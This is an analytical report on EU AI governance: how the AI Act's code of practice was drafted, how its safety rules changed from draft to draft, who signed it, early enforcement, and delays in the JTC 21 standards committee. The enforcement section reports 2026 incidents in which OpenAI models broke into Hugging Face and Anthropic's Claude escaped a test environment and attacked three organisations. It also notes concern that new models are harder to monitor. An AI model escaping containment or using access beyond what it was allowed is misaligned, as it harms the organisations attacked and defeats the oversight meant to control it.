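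The 4% figure is consistent with the campaigners' numbers. Four per cent of a thousand is about forty people, and the workshop list had a little over thirty companies, which would be roughly 8% of the approved organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and CCIA therefore agreed fairly closely on how many providers took part, but disagreed about whether that number mattered.

Thirteen people decided what the text said, without a vote by participants, and they met regularly with the providers. Making up only 4% of participants would have left the providers with no real chance in a vote, but under this arrangement it hurt them much less than Google implied. It may still have put them at some disadvantage, for example when the plenary chose which questions to put to the chairs. The balance of comments could also have affected the drafters' impression of what was reasonable, if hundreds asked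 for stricter rules and a few dozen asked for looser ones.

CCIA had a stronger case about haste. It objected that participants had ten days to comment on the first draft and would have to read the second over the end-of-year holidays. It also doubted that the experts could properly consider hundreds of responses in the couple of weeks it expected them to have. The European Writers' Council, which wanted stricter copyright rules than the companies CCIA represents, also complained to the Commission about a "rushed procedure". The complaint is therefore unlikely to have been a lobbying tactic, even though those companies wanted a lighter code and slower drafting would have suited some of them.

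Their shared complaint also complicates the usual contrast between an open process and a fast one. CCIA asked for more time between drafts and a greater role for providers. The writers also wanted more time, and they wanted to know who else was taking part. None of these changes would have shortened the process, and both would probably have disliked an earlier code.

### A process without procedural rules

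Ebers argued that, regardless of how much say companies had, a text that would shape how the Commission enforced the law needed rules about who could influence it and how. A 2012 EU regulation governs how standards bodies draft harmonised standards, but he pointed out that the code had only *Article 56*, which allows the AI Office to invite people and specifies almost nothing about what happens next. He also objected that academics, many without legal training or experience of standardisation, were leading the work.

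The chairs presented their work to the AI Board or its steering group twice in the winter of 2024, and to members of the European Parliament on 11 December, so Ebers went too far in writing that the drafting went ahead without input from the Parliament or oversight from the member states. His legal argument also relied on the Commission's power of formal approval, which the EU has since abolished.

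The AI Office could decide for itself how long participants had to comment, which groups got a workshop and whether outsiders saw the minutes, and it could change those decisions halfway through. The third draft arrived more than three weeks late, and participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had warned them. No rule obliged the chairs to explain why they accepted one objection and rejected another, so outsiders have trouble telling a reasonable concession from capture.

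Some participants were content with how the chairs used this freedom. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, praised the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" and thanked them for the civil society workshop. It also said that the draft still had significant shortcomings and that the Act left room for much stronger consumer protection. Because BEUC was losing the argument, its praise is fairly good evidence that the chairs listened politely and took questions seriously. The praise is weaker evidence that BEUC had influence, and BEUC limited its last comments to two topics because it expected few substantial changes.

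The think tank Chatham House took a similar view in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). It called the process inclusive and transparent, though the missing minutes weaken the claim of transparency. It also acknowledged complaints that the speed and the technical knowledge required had kept people out. It urged the AI Office to help the drafters publish a report on the problems they had met, such as how to keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded and which meetings to close. Such a report would have been useful to the Commission, which used the method again for its 2026 code on marking AI-generated content.

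### Copyright and safety in one process

The EU code combined two subjects with little in common. The copyright measures affect how every provider collects its training data, and they set technology companies against writers, publishers and musicians. The safety measures affect a handful of companies and address dangers such as a model helping someone build a weapon. The Act required a code to cover both subjects, and the AI Office chose to have them drafted by a single plenary on the same timetable.

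Copyright seems to have caused a bigger fight than safety. In a paper to the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the code's "make or break" chapter. The anonymous source at the AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". One person's impression is weak evidence, though the source worked on AI governance and had no obvious reason to play down the fight over safety.

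The way the work was organised suggests that the copyright fight took little of the drafters' time away from safety. Copyright had its own co-chair and its own meetings, and nine of the thirteen experts had no formal role in that chapter. In the third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments were about safety and security. Participants also addressed safety, sending in about 150 forms on risk assessment for the second draft and 107 for the third.

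The chapters did compete for attention. A civil society organisation with one employee working on the code had to choose which meetings to attend, as did journalists and members of parliament. The chapters also came out together, so a late dispute over copyright could hold up safety measures that the drafters had already finished. No public record shows which chapter caused the delay between March and July.

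Combining copyright and safety in one code may have helped the safety chapter. A company has a limited number of lobbyists and can make only so many threats not to sign, and those it used on copyright could not be used against model testing. The chairs might also have conceded points on copyright to keep companies willing to accept the safety measures, though nobody has produced evidence of such a trade. Separate codes would have ruled out such a trade, but they would have let the safety experts finish without waiting for the publishers.

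## How the EU code's safety rules changed from draft to draft

If companies weakened the EU code's safety rules, the text should show it. The chairs published three drafts before the final code, so a reader can compare four versions of the same rule. This section compares five rules for models with systemic risk: which risks every provider must assess, when outsiders evaluate a model, how much risk is too much, which accidents a provider reports, and how it treats employees who warn about dangers.

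Some wording changes between drafts did not affect what a company had to do. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the first two drafts in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. She noticed that "signatories will" had become "signatories commit to", and took this as an attempt to sound less prescriptive. The final code went back to "will" in its individual measures. The number of commitments on systemic risk also fell, from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final code, but largely because the chairs merged them.

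Losing the key performance indicators was more serious. The second draft attached these to its measures so that an inspector would know what to look for. In March 2025, the European Commission published the third draft with all of them removed and a notice that participants should not expect any in the final version. That made the code harder to check, though some indicators had added little. For example, one measure required companies to designate a contact point for copyright complaints, and its indicator was that they had designated one.

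| Rule | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every provider must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four; discrimination optional | The same four, plus a duty to consider fundamental rights | Looser, then partly restored |
| Outside evaluation | Before and after release | Before release only in some cases | Before release unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Before release, with two exceptions | Looser, then stricter |
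| Risk thresholds | At least one "intolerable" level | Levels linked to safeguards | Criteria set in advance | Measurable levels, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Clearer |
| Serious incidents | Track and report | A report admits no wrongdoing | Near misses included | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days; no separate reports of near misses | Clearer but narrower |
| Whistleblowers | Protections and a direct line to the AI Office | A separate commitment | A commitment not to retaliate | Examples of a healthy risk culture | Looser |

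### Large-scale illegal discrimination

The provider must analyse each risk on the mandatory list, define levels of severity for it and decide in advance which level would be unacceptable. For any other risk, the provider first decides whether the risk needs these steps.

The first draft named large-scale discrimination as one of six kinds of systemic risk, according to *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The other five were cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; automated AI research; and manipulation. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reduced the six to five by folding automated research into loss of human oversight. It defined the discrimination risk as "model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination". A propensity is something a model tends to do without anyone intending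 it, and the draft excluded deliberate misuse.

The second draft would have required a model's provider to assess the danger that many businesses using the model would reproduce its bias. For example, if a model that scores loan applications rates people from one ethnic group lower than equally reliable borrowers from another, fifty banks that build their software on it may all reproduce that bias.

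Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical words, to make the risk of discrimination optional. The third draft did so. A provider had to consider discrimination if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess it fully only if the risk was specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The provider of the loan-scoring model could skip the full assessment by pointing out that older and simpler models discriminate too.

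The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected a week after the draft appeared. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the AI Act itself names bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. It also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

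The chairs had justified the change by saying that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, dealt with such risks better. CDT examined those laws one by one. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that builds the loan software, and that company may be unable to change the underlying model. CDT concluded that often nobody would be required to assess discrimination by the model itself. This detailed answer was stronger than a general appeal to fundamental rights would have been.

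CDT also complained that privacy was on the third draft's optional list, but it was already among the second draft's "additional risks for consideration".

The critics got part of what they wanted, since the final code requires providers to do more about discrimination than the third draft did, though less than the second. Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, which still has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But the final text also lists five broad types of risk that a provider must consider when it looks for others. One type is risks to fundamental rights, with non-discrimination and privacy given as examples. The provider of the loan-scoring model therefore has to consider discrimination and describe to the AI Office how it searched for such risks. It may still conclude that the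 risk is not systemic and take no further steps on it.

### Why a matching request does not prove influence

The chairs made the change on discrimination after two companies asked for it, but they may have done so because of the Act's wording. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a lawyer who read those words strictly could have removed discrimination from the list even if Google had not asked. The AI Office also had doubts about the list before the third draft. In a note in the second draft, it suggested that the list might belong in the office's own guidelines instead.

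The law can't be the whole explanation, though, because the definition was the same in December 2024, when the chairs kept discrimination on the list, as in March 2025, when they removed it. The companies, the Commission's lawyers, or another of the 336 submissions on the second draft may have persuaded the chairs, or they may have reconsidered on their own.

The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's template. This is evidence of organised lobbying, but it doesn't show how the chairs reacted to it.

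Campaigners who look for matches between a company's requests and the next draft will also find some by chance. Suppose a company writes to ask for forty changes, ten of which the drafters would have made anyway for legal or technical reasons. The campaigners would count ten successes, though the letter had no effect. To detect influence, they would need to know whether the drafters made requested changes more often than similar changes that nobody requested.

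*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, puts the industry's case against that draft measure by measure. It allows a rough check because some of its requests succeeded and others failed. The chairs rejected its request to move harmful manipulation from the mandatory list to the optional one. Its argument, much like the one that had worked for discrimination, was that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities and that the Act dealt with it elsewhere. The chairs also refused to make outside evaluation voluntary, but they mostly accepted the request to drop reports of near misses.

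Three requests from one paper are too few to establish a rate of success, but they do show that the chairs didn't grant everything the industry asked for. The discrimination case also isn't the stronger kind of evidence for capture, because the chairs did not ignore the other side. They gave a reason, CDT criticized it, and the chairs then partly reversed their position. The minutes of the provider workshops might show what persuaded them in the first place.

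### Outside evaluation

The rule on involving independent experts went back and forth more than any other safety rule. The first draft required providers to involve them both before and after releasing a model, as Caroli described in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft did not specify who would qualify, and she noted that there were few such experts.

Many companies fought compulsory third-party evaluation harder than any other rule, objecting that it would be burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the Act. The second draft included a decision tree that required outside assessors before release only in leftover cases, and it stated that such an assessment was not a "de facto preapproval". Caroli called this probably the most notable concession to industry in the draft. Groups worried about catastrophic risks still wanted the requirement to be mandatory.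 Companies were not united against it, as Caroli reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wanted it to be mandatory.

In the third draft the chairs reversed direction. Providers would obtain independent assessments before putting a model on the market "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". CDT disliked most of that draft but welcomed this part, though it pointed out that assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had selected. They did not have to question a provider's decision to leave out discrimination, for example.

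The unsigned industry paper proposed that the code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, and only under three conditions: the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. A large company with its own safety team would not have met the second condition.

The final code uses two similar considerations but reverses the default. A provider must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless the provider has searched for suitable evaluators and failed to find any. Having in-house experts does not exempt a provider. The rule lost some prominence because it moved from its own commitment into an appendix, and it covers evaluations of the model rather than assessments of the risk as a whole, but it is still much stricter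 than the second draft's.

Opinions of the result depend partly on what people think a code is for. Ebers, writing about the third draft, held that compulsory outside evaluation goes beyond the Act. The industry paper made the same point, citing Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, which mentions internal or external testing as alternatives. If the legislators left that choice to providers, a code that removes it creates a new duty, which neither the chairs nor their thousand participants had a mandate to create. Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, welcomed the requirement.

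Supporters can partly answer the legal objection. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so if the best current practice includes outside testers, the code only describes what the Act already requires. A provider that disagrees can also decline to sign and demonstrate compliance in another way, although a regulator that has endorsed one method will probably expect an equally demanding alternative.

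The practical objection has weakened less. According to the industry paper, qualified assessors are few and there is no agreed way to judge their work, so spending money on them might do little for safety. The exception for providers that search for an assessor and fail to find one deals with the shortage, but it also gives them some reason not to search very hard.

One prediction from the theory of capture is that a requirement for outside evaluation, which is expensive for every large provider, would weaken or disappear in a process where those companies had special access. The requirement weakened once and then recovered, which counts against that prediction.

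### How much risk is too much

Under the first draft, providers were to define severity levels, including one at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The draft also included a question for participants about how to define these levels. Caroli thought this question was fundamental because AI developers, unlike engineers in aviation or energy, cannot measure intolerable risk and do not broadly agree on what it is.

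Nobody answered the question with a number, and the second draft instead suggested rules of the form "if a model has capability X, the provider adds safeguards Y". The third draft required providers to set acceptance criteria in advance, compare each model's risks with them, and use the result "to inform the decision" about whether to go ahead. It also required them to identify a procedure for deciding not to release a model, which CDT counted as an improvement.

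The final code states more plainly that providers must set measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Some of this was implicit in earlier drafts, so the change clarifies the rule more than it tightens it. An inspector can now check whether a provider had criteria before it tested the model and whether it followed them.

Each company still chooses its own criteria. Suppose one provider decides that a model is unacceptable if it helps a biology student complete two of the ten steps towards making a dangerous virus, and a second sets the threshold at six. If both test honestly and find that their models help with four steps, then under the code the first must hold its model back and the second may release its own. A thousand participants could criticise the wording of such a rule, but their comments were least likely to settle questions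 such as how much danger the public should accept.

The first draft had providers review their safety frameworks every year, and the second every six months. Caroli remarked that the Act sets no such interval and advised the drafters to treat timelines as help for companies rather than grounds for fines. The final code returned to yearly reviews. This diluted the rule slightly, though it was equally easy to check at either interval.

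### Accidents and near misses

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which each company could interpret generously. The final code replaces this phrase with deadlines that start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

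Companies worried about how incident reports might be used, so the second draft stated that reporting an incident "does not constitute an admission of wrongdoing". This concession eased the rule for companies without reducing the information the regulator would receive. It was probably useful, because a provider that expects its reports to appear in a lawsuit has reason to file as few as possible.

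A more consequential dispute concerned near misses, events that almost became serious incidents. The third draft required providers to record and report these too. The industry paper described the scope as unclear and recommended that the chairs limit the duty to confirmed incidents, as the Act does. The final code requires no separate reports of near misses and mentions them only as one kind of data that can accompany a report on a real incident.

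"Near miss" is hard to define for software. If a model refuses 999 dangerous requests and answers the thousandth with a recipe that doesn't work, a company could count one near miss, a thousand or none. But dropping the duty to report near misses leaves investigators with far fewer cases to study, and the AI Office will hear about a weakness only after it has hurt someone. The chairs could have kept the duty and defined the term.

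### Whistleblowers

Protection for employees who report dangers weakened with almost every version. The first draft called for whistleblower protections and a direct line to the AI Office. The second had a separate commitment titled "Whistleblowing protections". The third renamed it "Non-retaliation protections" and included two promises: not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks, and to remind staff once a year of an AI Office mailbox for such information, "if such a mailbox exists".

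The final code drops the separate commitment on non-retaliation. Measure 8.3 instead lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, along with telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy. A provider accused of punishing an employee could argue that it promoted a healthy culture in other ways, an argument the third draft would not have allowed.

The change to the whistleblower commitment is the clearest dilution among the five rules, and the published comments don't explain it. The industry paper criticizes a dozen other provisions but contains no request about whistleblowers. Somebody may have made one in private, or the chairs may have thought the commitment unnecessary because the Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. Unlike the voluntary code, that law is binding, but it covers breaches, and an engineer may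 want to report a danger that breaks no rule.

Campaigners would have missed this change if they had compared drafts only where companies were known to have lobbied. The old version also put little burden on the companies, so Stigler's argument about concentrated stakes doesn't predict the change very well.

### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI said other parts of the code would harm innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but it made the same promises on systemic risk as the other three companies.

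Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, which was broadly Ebers's argument.

The signatures don't clearly show how rigorous the safety chapter is. Most leading Western developers were willing to accept it, and a rule that a company has promised to follow is more useful than a stricter one it ignores. But several of these companies already had safety frameworks, so signing may have required few changes. xAI's choice is more informative than most because it publicly rejected the other two chapters but evidently found the safety chapter tolerable.

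### The first year of enforcement

For the first year after the duties took effect, the AI Office could advise providers but not punish them. It gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and the first formal letters it sent after that were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, wrote that the requests were less simple than the title suggested. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office had also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. These channels now do the job of the mailbox that the third draft had mentioned doubtfully.

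The office then had two accidents from that summer to investigate. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, described both as escapes from testing environments.

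In early October the Commission asked both companies for information about the attacks, according to a German news agency report, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a blog's summary of press coverage, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office's requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Outside evaluation, which the second draft had nearly abandoned, was therefore among the first subjects the regulator raised.

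The Commission asked the companies more questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined anyone or found anyone in breach.

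The main legal obstacle may be the scope of the Act, which the wording of the code can't change. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act exempts research, and both accidents happened during tests. But *Article 55* requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though legal experts had doubted in October that the Act reaches that far.

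The drafters anticipated this kind of danger. From the second draft onwards, the text listed models that evade human oversight, and the third draft extended incident reporting across "the entire model lifecycle", which the final code kept. But *Regulating AI Agents* observes that the final code offers little guidance on loss of control. The code does not discuss emergency stops or specific protocols for supervising AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Neither CDT's paper nor the unsigned industry paper included a request for rules on keeping a model contained during tests. These two papers are a tiny sample of the comments, but they are consistent with the worry that participants in a large consultation concentrate on what they already disagree about.

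### Which rules an inspector can use

The easiest provisions to enforce are those that set a deadline or require a document. A signatory must send the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The code also requires a report on each model by the time of release, though a company acting in good faith can delay it by up to fifteen business days. If the Act applies to the attack on Hugging Face, an inspector could compare the date OpenAI learned its models were involved with the date it notified the office. The outside-evaluation rule is nearly as easy to apply, since a provider must either have qualified outsiders test the model or show which exception it used.

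Rules that depend on "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" measures are much harder to enforce. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the code lists possible safeguards for agents, such as identifying them and monitoring incidents, but requires none of them. The provider chooses which safeguards to use and then defends its choice. This keeps the code usable as technology changes, but the AI Office has to argue about engineering with the company that built the model. An open letter summarised by Uuk, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

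Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, needed further guidance on how to interpret it. On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a report that interpreted the commitment as lawyers interpret statutes, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their place in the surrounding text, and their purpose. The report also drew on practice in other safety-critical industries. By then the AI Office had been able to enforce the underlying duties for almost three months.

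A rule that needs interpretation is not necessarily bad, and Measure 8.1, the report's main subject, is more specific than the rest of the commitment. Measure 8.2 requires that the people who manage risk have "appropriate resources", including staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, is even vaguer, and the chairs had put the protection of whistleblowers there.

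## The European AI standards committee: industry majority and missed deadlines

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code, and the other participants could only comment. For the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, the EU relies on a committee called JTC 21, whose members write the standards and whose national delegations vote on them. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The first JTC 21 standard to gain legal effect under the Act did so in October 2026, two months after the rules it supports were originally due to start.

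### How the committee writes a standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The drafters had to work from the proposal for the Act, as the Commission noted when it replaced the request with an amended one in 2025.

Someone who wants to help with the drafting normally joins a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, and asks it to appoint them. The appointed experts write drafts in five working groups and try to reach consensus. They represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. When a draft is ready, the national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The national delegations then vote on the final text, following positions their members at home have agreed on. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish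 the standard.

A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. If a member state or the European Parliament objects later, the Commission can withdraw the listing.

In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were observers on JTC 21, with no vote and no part in writing the standards. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts. Their checklist required reproducible tests and wording that left no room for arbitrary choices. They found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

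JTC 21 has not produced a standard for general-purpose models. The amended request covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, so it excludes the systemic-risk duties in *Article 55*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July 2026. None of the main documents it listed deals specifically with general-purpose models. The international committee on AI was working on guidance about the risks of generative AI, but guidance alone doesn't give providers a presumption of conformity. Providers of general-purpose models will probably depend on the EU code for some time.

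### How large the industry majority is

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 members, mostly from their LinkedIn profiles. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 presumably came from public authorities, standards bodies and similar organizations.

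In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission agreed that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also wrote that more than 200 experts had registered, so the sample missed at least 57 people. If the total was exactly 200, the true share of companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%.

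A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count, citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, depending on how the consultants are classified. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had described themselves as independent, the company share would fall to 38%. A consultant's independence depends on who pays them, but consultants on JTC 21 don't have to declare their clients publicly. The survey results are on a platform that only members can open, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or which category they chose.

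A headcount also misses coordination among members. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM on the committee, and reported that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw one company's employees support each other from different national delegations. Condorcet's argument for large groups depends on people judging independently, so seven colleagues following one company position add little more than one would.

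Organizations other than companies also hold some of the influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, though Dornier said only the vote would show whether the wider participation had an impact.

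The Commission's defence of the industry majority is more convincing on technical questions than on value judgements. Engineers who build AI systems are well placed to say what a system should record in its logs, but they have no special authority on how much bias is tolerable in software that ranks job applicants. This is the first time that harmonised standards have had to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining the term. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer such questions.

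### What it costs to take part

An independent expert usually has to pay a membership fee to a national standards body, plus travel and hotel costs for meetings. A multinational can join the national bodies in several countries where it has offices and promote the same position in each. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said he would advise such a company to send its best people to Germany and France and repeat the message elsewhere.

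The delegations reflect these costs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch national AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the members in France and two of 89 in Britain. Membership may also overstate how many people work on the text. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

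Newcomers also need time to learn the procedure. One person from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents, and then worked alongside people with twenty years of experience in standardisation. Most experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted described the barriers to meaningful civil society participation as prohibitive.

Confidentiality makes it harder for small organisations to share the work. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents and minutes from the public, and their code of conduct restricts what members can reveal about who said what. A campaigner who misses a meeting therefore can't read the minutes without becoming a member, and can't easily ask an outside specialist to review a draft.

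The EU pays for some participation. Four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers, have a legal right to take part but cannot vote. On average, the Commission gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the Environmental Coalition on Standards and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These sums cover work on all European standards, not just those for AI. A separate programme, StandICT.eu, funds individual experts.

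The two best-funded organisations are very active on JTC 21, which fits the prediction that paying for people's time improves balance. But funding doesn't fully explain how active an organisation is. The environmental coalition receives more than twice as much as the trade unions but mostly monitors the AI work, while the unions run the committee's inclusiveness group.

ETUC and Small Business Standards started that group in January 2023. It ran the survey of members, meets monthly and publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential, so it refers readers who want details to their national standards body. The group also proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive, but these are on the same closed platform as the survey.

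### How late the standards are

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, so companies would have time to apply them before the high-risk rules began on 2 August 2026. Three CEN-CENELEC catalogue entries, *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, show when each draft was due to enter public enquiry and when it did. The due dates may already reflect earlier postponements.

| Draft standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Delay |
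|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 8 months |
| Logging | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 15 months |

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went to enquiry in May 2026. The catalogue lists expected publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and May 2027 for the logging standard.

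By late October 2026, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole procedure. It tells companies how to organise the development, documentation and maintenance of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* lists 11 June 2026 as the date its approval stage closed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

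By then the EU had postponed the rules. In its proposal to amend the Act, the European Commission (2025) blamed the lack of harmonised standards, along with delays in designating national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the high-risk duties would have started. The amendment delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts or medical devices, has until August 2028. The duties for stand-alone systems stayed the same, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

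The delay therefore left people without protection that the law had promised, even though nobody had weakened a requirement. A job applicant rejected by a badly tested system in 2027 can't rely on duties that don't yet apply.

### Why they are late

JTC 21 missed its deadlines but worked faster than European standards committees usually do. The Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years. EN 18286 took a little over three years from the request to publication, and the logging standard will take about four if it is published on the date forecast in the catalogue. The comparison is rough, since the Commission may count from a different starting point and JTC 21 had already existed for two years when the request arrived. Still, a timetable of about two years for a whole set of standards would have been ambitious for any consensus committee. The EU code took about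 a year, but its drafters didn't need to reach consensus.

The scope of the request made the timetable harder to meet. The committee had to write several interdependent standards for a law that was still changing, on a subject that harmonised standards had never covered. In February 2025, Commission officials found problems with technical detail and with how the standards fit together, as one would expect under those conditions. This explanation is the best supported because it rests on the Commission's own account rather than on anonymous interviews.

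The best-documented conflict was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations should manage their AI work. According to an expert on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard. Opponents objected that it covered organisations, whereas the Act regulates products. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation, which might have let a company weigh people's rights against its profits. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and changing the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that the dispute delayed the start of the quality management work by more than a year.

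The war-of-attrition model predicts a long fight between well-resourced sides. Yet the quality management standard was the first to be ready, so this dispute can't explain why the others were later. Having an existing text to correct may even have helped the drafters make up some of the lost time.

The companies did not get what they wanted, either, because the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act. Adopting it unchanged would not have brought a presumption of conformity, so there was little point in doing so. The Commission's power to reject the result mattered more here than the industry majority in the committee. The companies kept some influence over the wording, since the Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard also edited the European one.

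Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies were deliberately delaying to keep the work at the international level, where they face fewer critics. The companies would have had a motive, since a provider that can sell its product without a standard loses little by waiting, and the EU responded to the delay by giving companies another 16 months to comply. But nobody has produced evidence of a plan, and companies that have already invested in compliance also want legal certainty. Late standards hurt small firms most because they can't afford lawyers to interpret the Act.

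Inexperience probably contributed to the delays at first, when the committee was new and standards professionals were working with newcomers who knew about rights or AI but not about the procedure. It is a less plausible reason for drafts still being late in 2026. Simcoe tried to separate these causes for internet standards, but no study has separated them for JTC 21.

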